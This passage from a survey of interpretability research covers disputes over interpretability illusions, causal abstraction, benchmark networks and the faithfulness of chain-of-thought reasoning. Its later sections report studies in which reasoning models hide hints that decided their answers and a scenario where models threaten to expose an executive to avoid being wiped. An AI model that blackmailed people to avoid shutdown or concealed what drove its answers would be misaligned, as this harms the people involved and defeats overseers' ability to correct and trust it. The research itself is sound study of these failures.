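| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but almost none of it in the residual stream. Patching the whole MLP layer did not help switch the answer. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They suggest that dormant pathways also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had found little.

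Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They judge an algorithm by how well it predicts and controls the network's behaviour under interventions. They argue that an algorithm with an IIA of 100 percent faithfully explains how the network behaves under those interventions. On this view, a direction with a disconnected part is just a fact about how the network represents information, since inputs can produce activations in dimensions that later layers ignore.

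Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions would reject the genuine unit h₃. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5. But the vector has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. They mistakenly state that rescaling it would make the shortfall larger, when the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because the output depends on a single combination of the hidden units. The test therefore can't separate the two in the toy network, and Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, since a different choice of axes would reverse the roles.

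The evidence from GPT-2 matters more. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results as Makelov and colleagues, with an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. They consider 4 percent a failure to find anything, and conclude that there is no illusion to explain. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three components that each removed half of the original answer's lead would be enough to switch it. On that view, the MLP's effect is too large to ignore, since it removes nearly half of the lead.

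Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, which was on stored facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, so the algorithm being tested was little more than "give the source's answer". A direction trained on one pair can also easily overfit.

Much of this disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to control the toy network can use h₂. But Makelov and colleagues are right to ask for more than control from a causal chain that explains an ordinary answer, because h₂ is 0 whenever nobody intervenes. Patching the whole component is a useful first check, although it would also show no effect if the component contained two real signals that cancelled out.

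### Flexible maps and random networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a broader objection. DAS originally used rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map. They prove that, without further restrictions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
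- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to assign separate parts to the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows why such a map can exist. After a swap, the new coordinates combine one part from [4, 5, 6] with the rest from [1, 3, 5]. If no real input produces this combination, the map can convert it back into any activation that makes the network output 14. The second assumption means that the original inputs can be identified from the parts, and the third guarantees that a suitable activation exists. The map can do this for every pair of inputs, much like a lookup table, whether or not the network ever calculates S₁.

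The theorem doesn't show that researchers would find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the pairs either both match or both differ. With rotations and similar linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that compares each pair separately was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. Nonlinear maps also reached an IIA above 80 percent on networks with random weights. These networks had not learned to compare vectors, so for this algorithm the result is hard to attribute to anything but the map.

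The maps did not work for every algorithm. For one that copies the first vector and then calculates the answer in a single step, the IIA stayed around 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues attributed this failure to the limited capacity of their maps.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for random models and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. The result for random models goes beyond the theorem, because they don't satisfy its fifth assumption.

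Probes have the same problem, since a sufficiently powerful probe can learn a task by itself. The problem remains if researchers swap activations instead of reading them but also train a powerful map that determines what each swap does.

### Which restrictions help?

As the largest Pythia model trained, the IIA with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the IIA with the most complex maps was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model represents the variable linearly, but admit they can't justify this formally. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

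The other approach is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA of the nonlinear maps was low. Testing with new names is more demanding than testing with new sentences that contain familiar names, because it exposes maps that memorise names.

Philosophers have faced a similar difficulty in saying when a physical system implements a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the possibility of allowing only "natural" parts of a system to stand for variables. Another condition is that each variable must have its own separate block of the network. This matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a variable is represented. But requiring separate blocks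 is not enough if a flexible map can first redefine the coordinates, because the maps in the theorem already meet that requirement.

Linear maps can be misleading too, because they can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Parasite Features*). In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary language model has an extra neuron g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" but has no connection to the output. Suppose another direction n controls the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for both.

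A linear map can use the coordinates g and n − 2g. For "man", these are −1 and 1. Replacing only the first coordinate with its value for "woman" gives 1 and 1. Converting back gives n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the verb becomes plural. By this test, the model appears to choose plural verbs for women, although the output doesn't depend on g at all. With these numbers, a rotation could raise n to at most 0, but if g were −2 and 2 instead, a rotation could also make n positive. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes such parasite features harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

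Sutter and colleagues found this false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. No one would propose that link as an explanation of the model, but their other main example, carrying in addition, is more plausible. In the sum 27 + 64 = 91, the units add to 11, so an ordinary algorithm carries a 1. If the carry comes instead from 18 + 11, where it is 0, the algorithm predicts 81. Earlier attempts to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations had failed. The slightly more flexible map succeeded on problems that the researchers had not used for training.

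Further checks suggested that the model does not use this feature to carry. Removing the two dimensions the map had found lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a genuine carry should not do. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two directions could be aligned for a real feature, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural.

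No single check is conclusive. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide the effect of removing a real carry feature, and they do not require the two directions in a parasite feature to be at right angles. But together the checks give evidence that the IIA cannot provide. Removing the feature tests whether ordinary addition depends on it, and the other two checks help to show whether the link between the carry signal and the answer comes from the model or the map. The problem would remain even if only one alignment passed the test, since that alignment could itself be parasitic.

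## How many explanations pass the tests in small networks

Nobody knows the true causal chains in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't tell when a wrong one has passed a test. They can get around this problem by using small networks. They can build a network that runs a known algorithm and see whether their methods find it, or train one so small that they can check every possible explanation.

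### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. Researchers write the program in RASP, a language with two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The other selects some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

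One example calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x":

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? (MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler turns the program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then converts each step into an attention or MLP block, assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, and writes out the weights. The causal chain, which runs from the tokens through the "is it x?" variable to the share, is therefore known in advance.

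Compiled models are much tidier than trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share a dimension. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they use only hard attention, in which a head either reads a position or ignores it, and that they often have more layers than they need. A discovery method might succeed on a compiled model only because the model is so simple, or fail for reasons that would not apply to a trained network.

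Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream. The program above normally uses 14 dimensions, and the compressed version worked about as well with six. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original model had a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seemed to encode the position as a single number. Training had changed how the model worked even though all its other weights were frozen, so the original program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation.

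### Training a network around a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the known answer while making the weights more natural. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They built on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of an algorithm to part of a new network. During training, they made the same swaps in the algorithm and the network, and adjusted the network's weights until the outputs matched.

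An explanation can pass these tests even when units it leaves out affect the network's output. Suppose the algorithm calculates m = 3x and outputs m + 2. A network with three units, a = 3x, b = x and c = −x, could output a + b + c + 2. It gives the right answer for every x, and replacing a with its value for another input always has the effect the algorithm predicts for m. But at x = 1, replacing b with its value for x = 2 changes the output from 5 to 6, although b has no role in the algorithm.

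Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained the models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data. The resulting models' weights were distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks. But zero-ablating components outside the circuits still affected the output. The circuits may not be entirely correct, or zero ablation may be misleading here, since the training allows outside components to contribute a constant.

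Gupta and colleagues then tested five discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, but its variant EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the test could have missed a real difference.

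They also call the benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That claim is too strong, because plain EAP did poorly on these models but as well as EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, an ordinary trained model. They found very small gradients in the benchmark models, possibly because the training had been so thorough, which would explain EAP's poor results.

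### Every explanation of an XOR network

Testing a method on a network with a planted circuit shows whether the method finds that circuit, but not how many other explanations would pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass for a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

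The researchers ran every possible subgraph with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. To interpret each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

One reason so many explanations pass is that the interpretation of a neuron depends on the activation cutoff the researcher uses to separate 0 from 1. In a second XOR network, one neuron was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one was 1, and least active when both were 1. This neuron computes "neither input is 1" with a cutoff of 0.321 and "the inputs are not both 1" with a cutoff of −0.003.

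Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. In the same circuit, call the two neurons before the output P and Q. One reading says that the output neuron computes "not P", and another says "Q and not P":

| Inputs | P | Q | Not P | Q and not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readings disagree only in the last row, which no input produces but an intervention could. When only one input is 1, a researcher could set Q to the value it has when both are 1 and see whether the output stays at 1. The search for readings did not include such interventions, so some of the readings in the total passed only because the test was weak.

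Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. This time they used interventions, and required an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. They tried only two algorithms, but 159 mappings from the algorithms' variables to the network's neurons passed.

That network was an extreme case. In the second XOR network, the researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR, of which four passed, with 12 mappings between them. Some of these 12 are hardly different. Two of the formulas are

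(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

The formulas place their intermediate steps in the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1. But each formula could also place one of its steps in either of two neurons, and those two placements do disagree about the causal chain.

In networks of this size trained on a single gate without noise, the search for circuits found 107,000 readings on average, while the search with interventions found 9.9 mappings. The two searches cover different sets of candidates, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, interventions probably rule out many explanations that only fit the network's ordinary behaviour.

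### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues found more valid explanations when they enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, although a larger network could have fewer if most of it were inactive. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true numbers of circuits and readings are higher, because they considered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network.

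Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The researchers had expected this, since a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. Adding noise to the inputs during training lowered the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit then had so many more readings that the total rose to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, so multiple explanations can arise without training. These networks really do compute the gate, so the explanations are not false discoveries like the sentiment probe's success on a random BERT.

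For a more realistic task, the researchers trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of images. The network had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a small final part with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1. They could enumerate circuits only in the final part, where they found 3,209. Any of these can be attached to the unaltered first part, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. The problem therefore persists with realistic data and a larger network upstream. But the researchers searched only the final part, which they had made narrow enough to search and which is about as small as the XOR network.

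### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for each of its parameters. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if the criteria for a good explanation leave only one standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates a lack of identifiability from other problems that can look similar:

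| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A new sample of prompts gives a different circuit | More data, repeated searches |
| Measuring the wrong quantity | A probe's accuracy counts as evidence that the model uses the information | A test that matches the claim |
| Lack of identifiability | All 85 circuits compute XOR | Different tests, or fewer permitted explanations |

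More data would not help to choose among the 85 XOR circuits, because they all give the correct output for each of the network's four possible inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit may not help either, as with the OR network. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Adding a different kind of test can narrow the choice of explanations. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tests candidate circuits in another small network by patching each circuit as a whole. Several circuits had perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Two further tests patched everything outside the circuit instead, to see whether the rest of the network could restore the answer or destroy it. One set of neurons scored best on both of these tests, but the tests could not distinguish between several ways of connecting those neurons.

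### Surrogate models and randomised controls

*The Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that researchers fit to a network in order to answer questions about it. They have to specify the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

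where D is the size of the error on one question. An explanation is identifiable if no other has an equally low L. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L is simply 1 − IIA.

Adding tests can reduce the number of perfect explanations, as single-component interventions did for the OR network, but can never increase it. Dropping tests therefore can't make an explanation more certain. Researchers can also narrow the kinds of explanation they consider, but they should report this choice as an assumption. If several explanations remain tied, they should report all of them.

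The proposal also includes a test against randomised networks. Researchers apply the same method to B networks in which they have deliberately scrambled something, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches.

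What researchers can learn from a randomised model depends on which parts they randomise. To test the probe that predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and about 38 percent was still recoverable after the last random layer. If the researchers had compared the probe with guessing, they would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

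Randomised controls are good at detecting results that would have appeared anyway, but they don't solve the identifiability problem. Explanations with the same score also get the same p-value, so all 85 XOR circuits would pass or fail together.

### An audit of published assumptions

Researchers can also make an explanation identifiable by assuming that some alternatives are false. Activation patching, for example, supports a claim about the usual mechanism only if the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten well-known interpretability papers stated such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, although six discussed some of them. Five of the ten treated a measure such as circuit faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim required, and three more partly did so.

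Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measure for assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two people who coded the papers.

The audit is weaker evidence than it appears from these figures. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so they do not present the results as an estimate for the whole field. For the other 30, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The second zero is therefore almost no evidence that the papers lack one. The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

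At least one judgement in the smaller audit seems too harsh. Lin and Liu record no test in the indirect-object paper that could have counted against its assumptions. But one assumption they list for patching is that the circuit is complete, and in that paper Wang and colleagues tested this and reported large failures.

Lin and Liu's recommendation is still reasonable. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. They recognise that this could become a formality. Listing the assumptions would not have reduced the number of XOR circuits, but readers would have known that the choice of one circuit rested on something other than the test results.

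### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

One reply is that an explanation need only predict and control a network's behaviour, as Wu and colleagues argued in the dispute over dormant pathways. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, there would be little reason to worry about which to choose.

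The XOR explanations are not equivalent in this way, because "not P" and "Q and not P" predict different outputs when a researcher changes Q. An explanation that is good enough for predicting answers may therefore be a poor guide to which neuron to edit. Someone who takes the practical view still has to say which predictions matter. For a causal chain, these include predictions about what would happen if each state were different, and rival explanations are likely to differ on them.

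It is less clear how far the results apply to large language models. Four possible inputs place few constraints on an explanation, whereas a language model can receive an enormous variety of text, and each new prompt could rule out some candidates. The number of explanations also fell as networks learned more gates, which gives some reason for optimism because language models learn many tasks. But the number grew quickly with network size. Researchers also accept circuits in language models that reproduce only part of the behaviour, and this looser standard allows more candidates to pass.

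Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Makou and colleagues' repeated searches in Pythia models gave different circuits for the same task, which is some evidence that the problem persists. The counts from XOR networks can't be used to estimate how many explanations a large model has, but finding one circuit that works is not a reason to think it is the only one.

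## Written reasoning as part of the chain

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, can be part of a causal chain because it becomes input for the tokens that follow. Whether the text helps to cause the answer is a separate question from whether it correctly describes the answer's internal causes.

A written step can accurately report a model's reasoning without the answer depending on it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" and then answers "Austin". If its layers can get from Dallas to Texas to Austin without any writing, as the internal graph of the Dallas prompt suggests, deleting the sentence will not change the answer, even though the sentence is an accurate report.

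Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a remark that a professor favours answer B. The remark leads the model to write facts that support B, and those facts lead it to choose B. This written reasoning helps to cause the answer, but someone who read only the reasoning would not learn that the remark influenced it.

Researchers use the word "faithful" for both questions, so a claim that some reasoning is faithful means little unless the reader knows how they tested it.

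### Cutting and corrupting the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. A 175-billion-parameter model, trained as an assistant, generated 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. Most samples were three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each sample off at different points, starting before the first sentence, and asked the model for an answer. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning the conclusion was already settled when the model wrote the reasoning.

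In a second test, a language model replaced one sentence of the original model's reasoning with a mistaken version, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly answered 7.2 percent. With 24 changed to 20, it calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

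The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, taken over all the places where the researchers cut the text or added a mistake:

| Task | Text cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
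| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The gain in accuracy from written reasoning is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy on the logic questions by only one percentage point, but only the algebra answers depended on it more. On most tasks, larger models depended on their reasoning less than smaller ones did.

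Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. The benefit of reasoning therefore doesn't come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the wording probably carried no useful information beyond its plain meaning.

These tests concern only the first question. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as in the Dallas example. A high score shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text may still omit other things the answer depends on.

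### Hints that the model does not mention

Researchers can test whether written reasoning reports a cause of the model's answer by adding a hint to the prompt, checking that it changes the answer, and looking for any mention of it in the reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such hints could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Researchers at Anthropic later found similar omissions in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in a question, even though its answer clearly depended on one.

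*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models, even after correcting for false positives.

The type of hint also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined more than 10,000 cases in which a text hint had influenced a reasoning model's answer, with a Sonnet model from Anthropic judging whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

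| Type of hint | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The first two types of hint put social pressure on the model, while the last two involve breaking rules. The researchers had expected models to acknowledge obvious hints more often than subtle ones, but the results did not follow that order. Models also differed widely. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the influence of consistency hints in only 13.9 percent of cases. A single percentage for "faithfulness" therefore depends heavily on which hints and models the researchers include.

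Training can encourage these omissions. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning, with hints that were correct 75 percent of the time. During ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them. Rewarding correct answers encourages the model to use the hints but not to report them. Four changes to the training method substantially increased how often the model mentioned the hints. One of them also made the model much more accurate on problems with wrong hints, so it partly prevented the model from copying the hints.

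*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Leaving out one cause does not make the rest of the text false. But if the hint decided the answer, a causal chain that starts with the first sentence of the reasoning omits the deciding cause.

### Resampling one sentence

Hint tests deal with causes outside the text. To find out which sentences inside it matter, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same beginning can lead to many different continuations. For each sentence, the researchers did the following:

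1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model write 100 continuations, each with its own replacement for the sentence.
2. Cut the text just after the sentence and let the model write another 100.
3. Discard continuations from the first group if the replacement means much the same as the original. A separate model measures the similarity.
4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

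One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 needs only three, because its binary form, 0110, loses its leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was at first likely to answer 20. When it began converting the number to decimal in its 13th sentence, the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply.

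Suppose, with invented counts, that resampling this sentence gives:

| Continuations | Number | Reached 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 80 |
| Replaced by one with the same meaning | 60 | 48 |
| Replaced by one with a different meaning | 40 | 10 |

Without step 3, the comparison would be between 80 percent and 58 percent. Most of the replacements also propose the conversion, so they hide its effect. With step 3, the comparison is between 80 percent and 25 percent. Bogdan and colleagues summarise the difference with KL divergence, which here is

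0.25 × ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ 0.70

Without step 3 it would be only 0.13.

This comparison is good causal evidence because both groups share the same earlier text and differ only in the random choice of tokens, much like a randomised trial. However, the effect is relative to what the model would otherwise have written, and the estimate becomes unreliable if very few replacements differ in meaning.

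Cutting the text and forcing an immediate answer, as in the earlier tests, does not reveal the importance of the 13th sentence, because at that point the model has decided to convert the number but has not yet done so. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to ten mathematics problems. Sentences containing calculations appeared most important when they forced an immediate answer, but with resampling, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or questioned its earlier work. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results.

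### Links between sentences

The same continuations can show whether one sentence leads to another. The strength of a link is

P(later sentence appears | earlier sentence kept) − P(later sentence appears | earlier sentence replaced)

A sentence counts as appearing if the continuation contains one with a similar meaning. If "Let me check that" appears in 70 of 100 continuations with the earlier sentence and in 10 of 40 without it, the strength of the link is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. A negative value means the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely.

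In another problem, the model counted how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a book. After its calculation gave 89, it wrote that this seemed "quite a large difference" and decided to go through each step again. The calculation raised the probability of the doubt by 0.24, and the doubt raised the probability of the recheck by 0.32. If the calculation influenced the recheck only through the doubt, its total effect would be about 0.24 × 0.32 = 0.08, but the measured effect was 0.17. This comparison is rough because the two links come from different points in the text, but it suggests that the calculation also prompts a recheck in other ways.

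Resampling measures the total effect of one sentence on another. To estimate the direct effect, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. In the base-16 problem, this gave a chain in which the model decided to recheck the answer of 20, discovered that the two answers disagreed, and explained that leading zeros do not count.

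The link strengths from the two methods agree only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is natural because the methods measure different effects. But blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so a single strong link found this way needs further support.

Researchers can draw a graph between individual tokens more quickly by using gradients. For each token the model wrote, they calculate gradient times input for every earlier token, keep the links with the highest scores, and trace them back from the answer. If a model has written out its reasoning about Dallas, the graph might lead from "Dallas" in the question to "Texas" in the reasoning and then to "Austin". This method needs about one backward pass for each token it explains, whereas resampling a text of 144 sentences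 takes 14,400 continuations.

Like gradients in general, the scores describe only tiny changes to a token's embedding, which correspond to no actual word. They also hold the rest of the text fixed. If a plan matters because it leads the model to write different sentences, its influence is spread over many arrows, and the graph does not show what the model would have written without the plan. Resampling lets the later text change, so it is a better test of such a plan's influence.

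### Ideas that come back

A model can return to an idea after researchers remove it. In the invented example, 40 continuations started without the conversion to decimal, and ten of them still reached 19. Suppose that 12 of the 40 proposed the conversion later, and nine of those 12 reached 19. Of the 28 that never proposed it, only one reached 19. When researchers use only those 28 as the baseline, the conversion appears to raise the success rate to 80 percent from about 4 percent, rather than from 25 percent. The later sentence hides the effect of removing the original one, just as a backup attention head hides the effect of an ablation.

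*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this in two ways. It measures a sentence's resilience, the number of times the reasoning must be resampled before the sentence's content stops reappearing. It also calculates the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the content never returns. The drawback of the second measure is that it selects continuations by what happens after the cut. Shorter continuations are more likely to be selected because they have fewer chances to return to the idea, and they may differ from the others in other ways too.

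Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a fictional scenario that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic designed. An AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often contains statements such as "My primary goal is survival." Macar's team took 20 such cases from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and resampled every sentence 100 times.

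Statements about survival were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For something that happens half the time, a divergence of 0.002 is a change of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. The labelling rules strengthen this contrast because they counted plans that emphasised survival as statements about survival, which should have made that category look more important.

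Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations. Their evidence shows that writing the sentence makes little difference, but the motive could still matter. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt when the sentence is removed, and the model's internal states may represent the threat whether or not the model writes about it. They recognise this limit and describe their result as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

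The researchers also compared different ways of editing the reasoning. Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on blackmail when they were handwritten or copied from elsewhere. Sentences that the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and some removed blackmail entirely. The model also continued as if the inserted sentence were not there after 24.5 percent of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4 percent of resampled ones. Earlier tests that inserted mistakes from another source may therefore have underestimated how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

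### How an unmentioned hint affects the text

Macar and colleagues also tested how a hint leads to an answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with remarks that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let it continue 100 times.

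This is activation patching applied to sentences instead of activations. The sentences carry any influence the hint had on them, but the hint itself can no longer affect the answer directly. The model gave the suggested answer more often as it received more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also reduced by 30 percent how often the model wrote "Wait", a word that often begins a correction.

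Some increase was inevitable because every chosen text ended with the suggested answer. The gradual rise is more informative, since it suggests that the hint influenced many small choices. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The text helps produce the answer, and each sentence may be reasonable in itself, so a reader looking for a single false statement might miss the hint's influence.

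Something similar happened when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. The model almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity in its reasoning, but it wrote different things about the same résumé depending on the name at the top. On average across eight résumés, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the resampling results.

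### Concepts shared with direct answers

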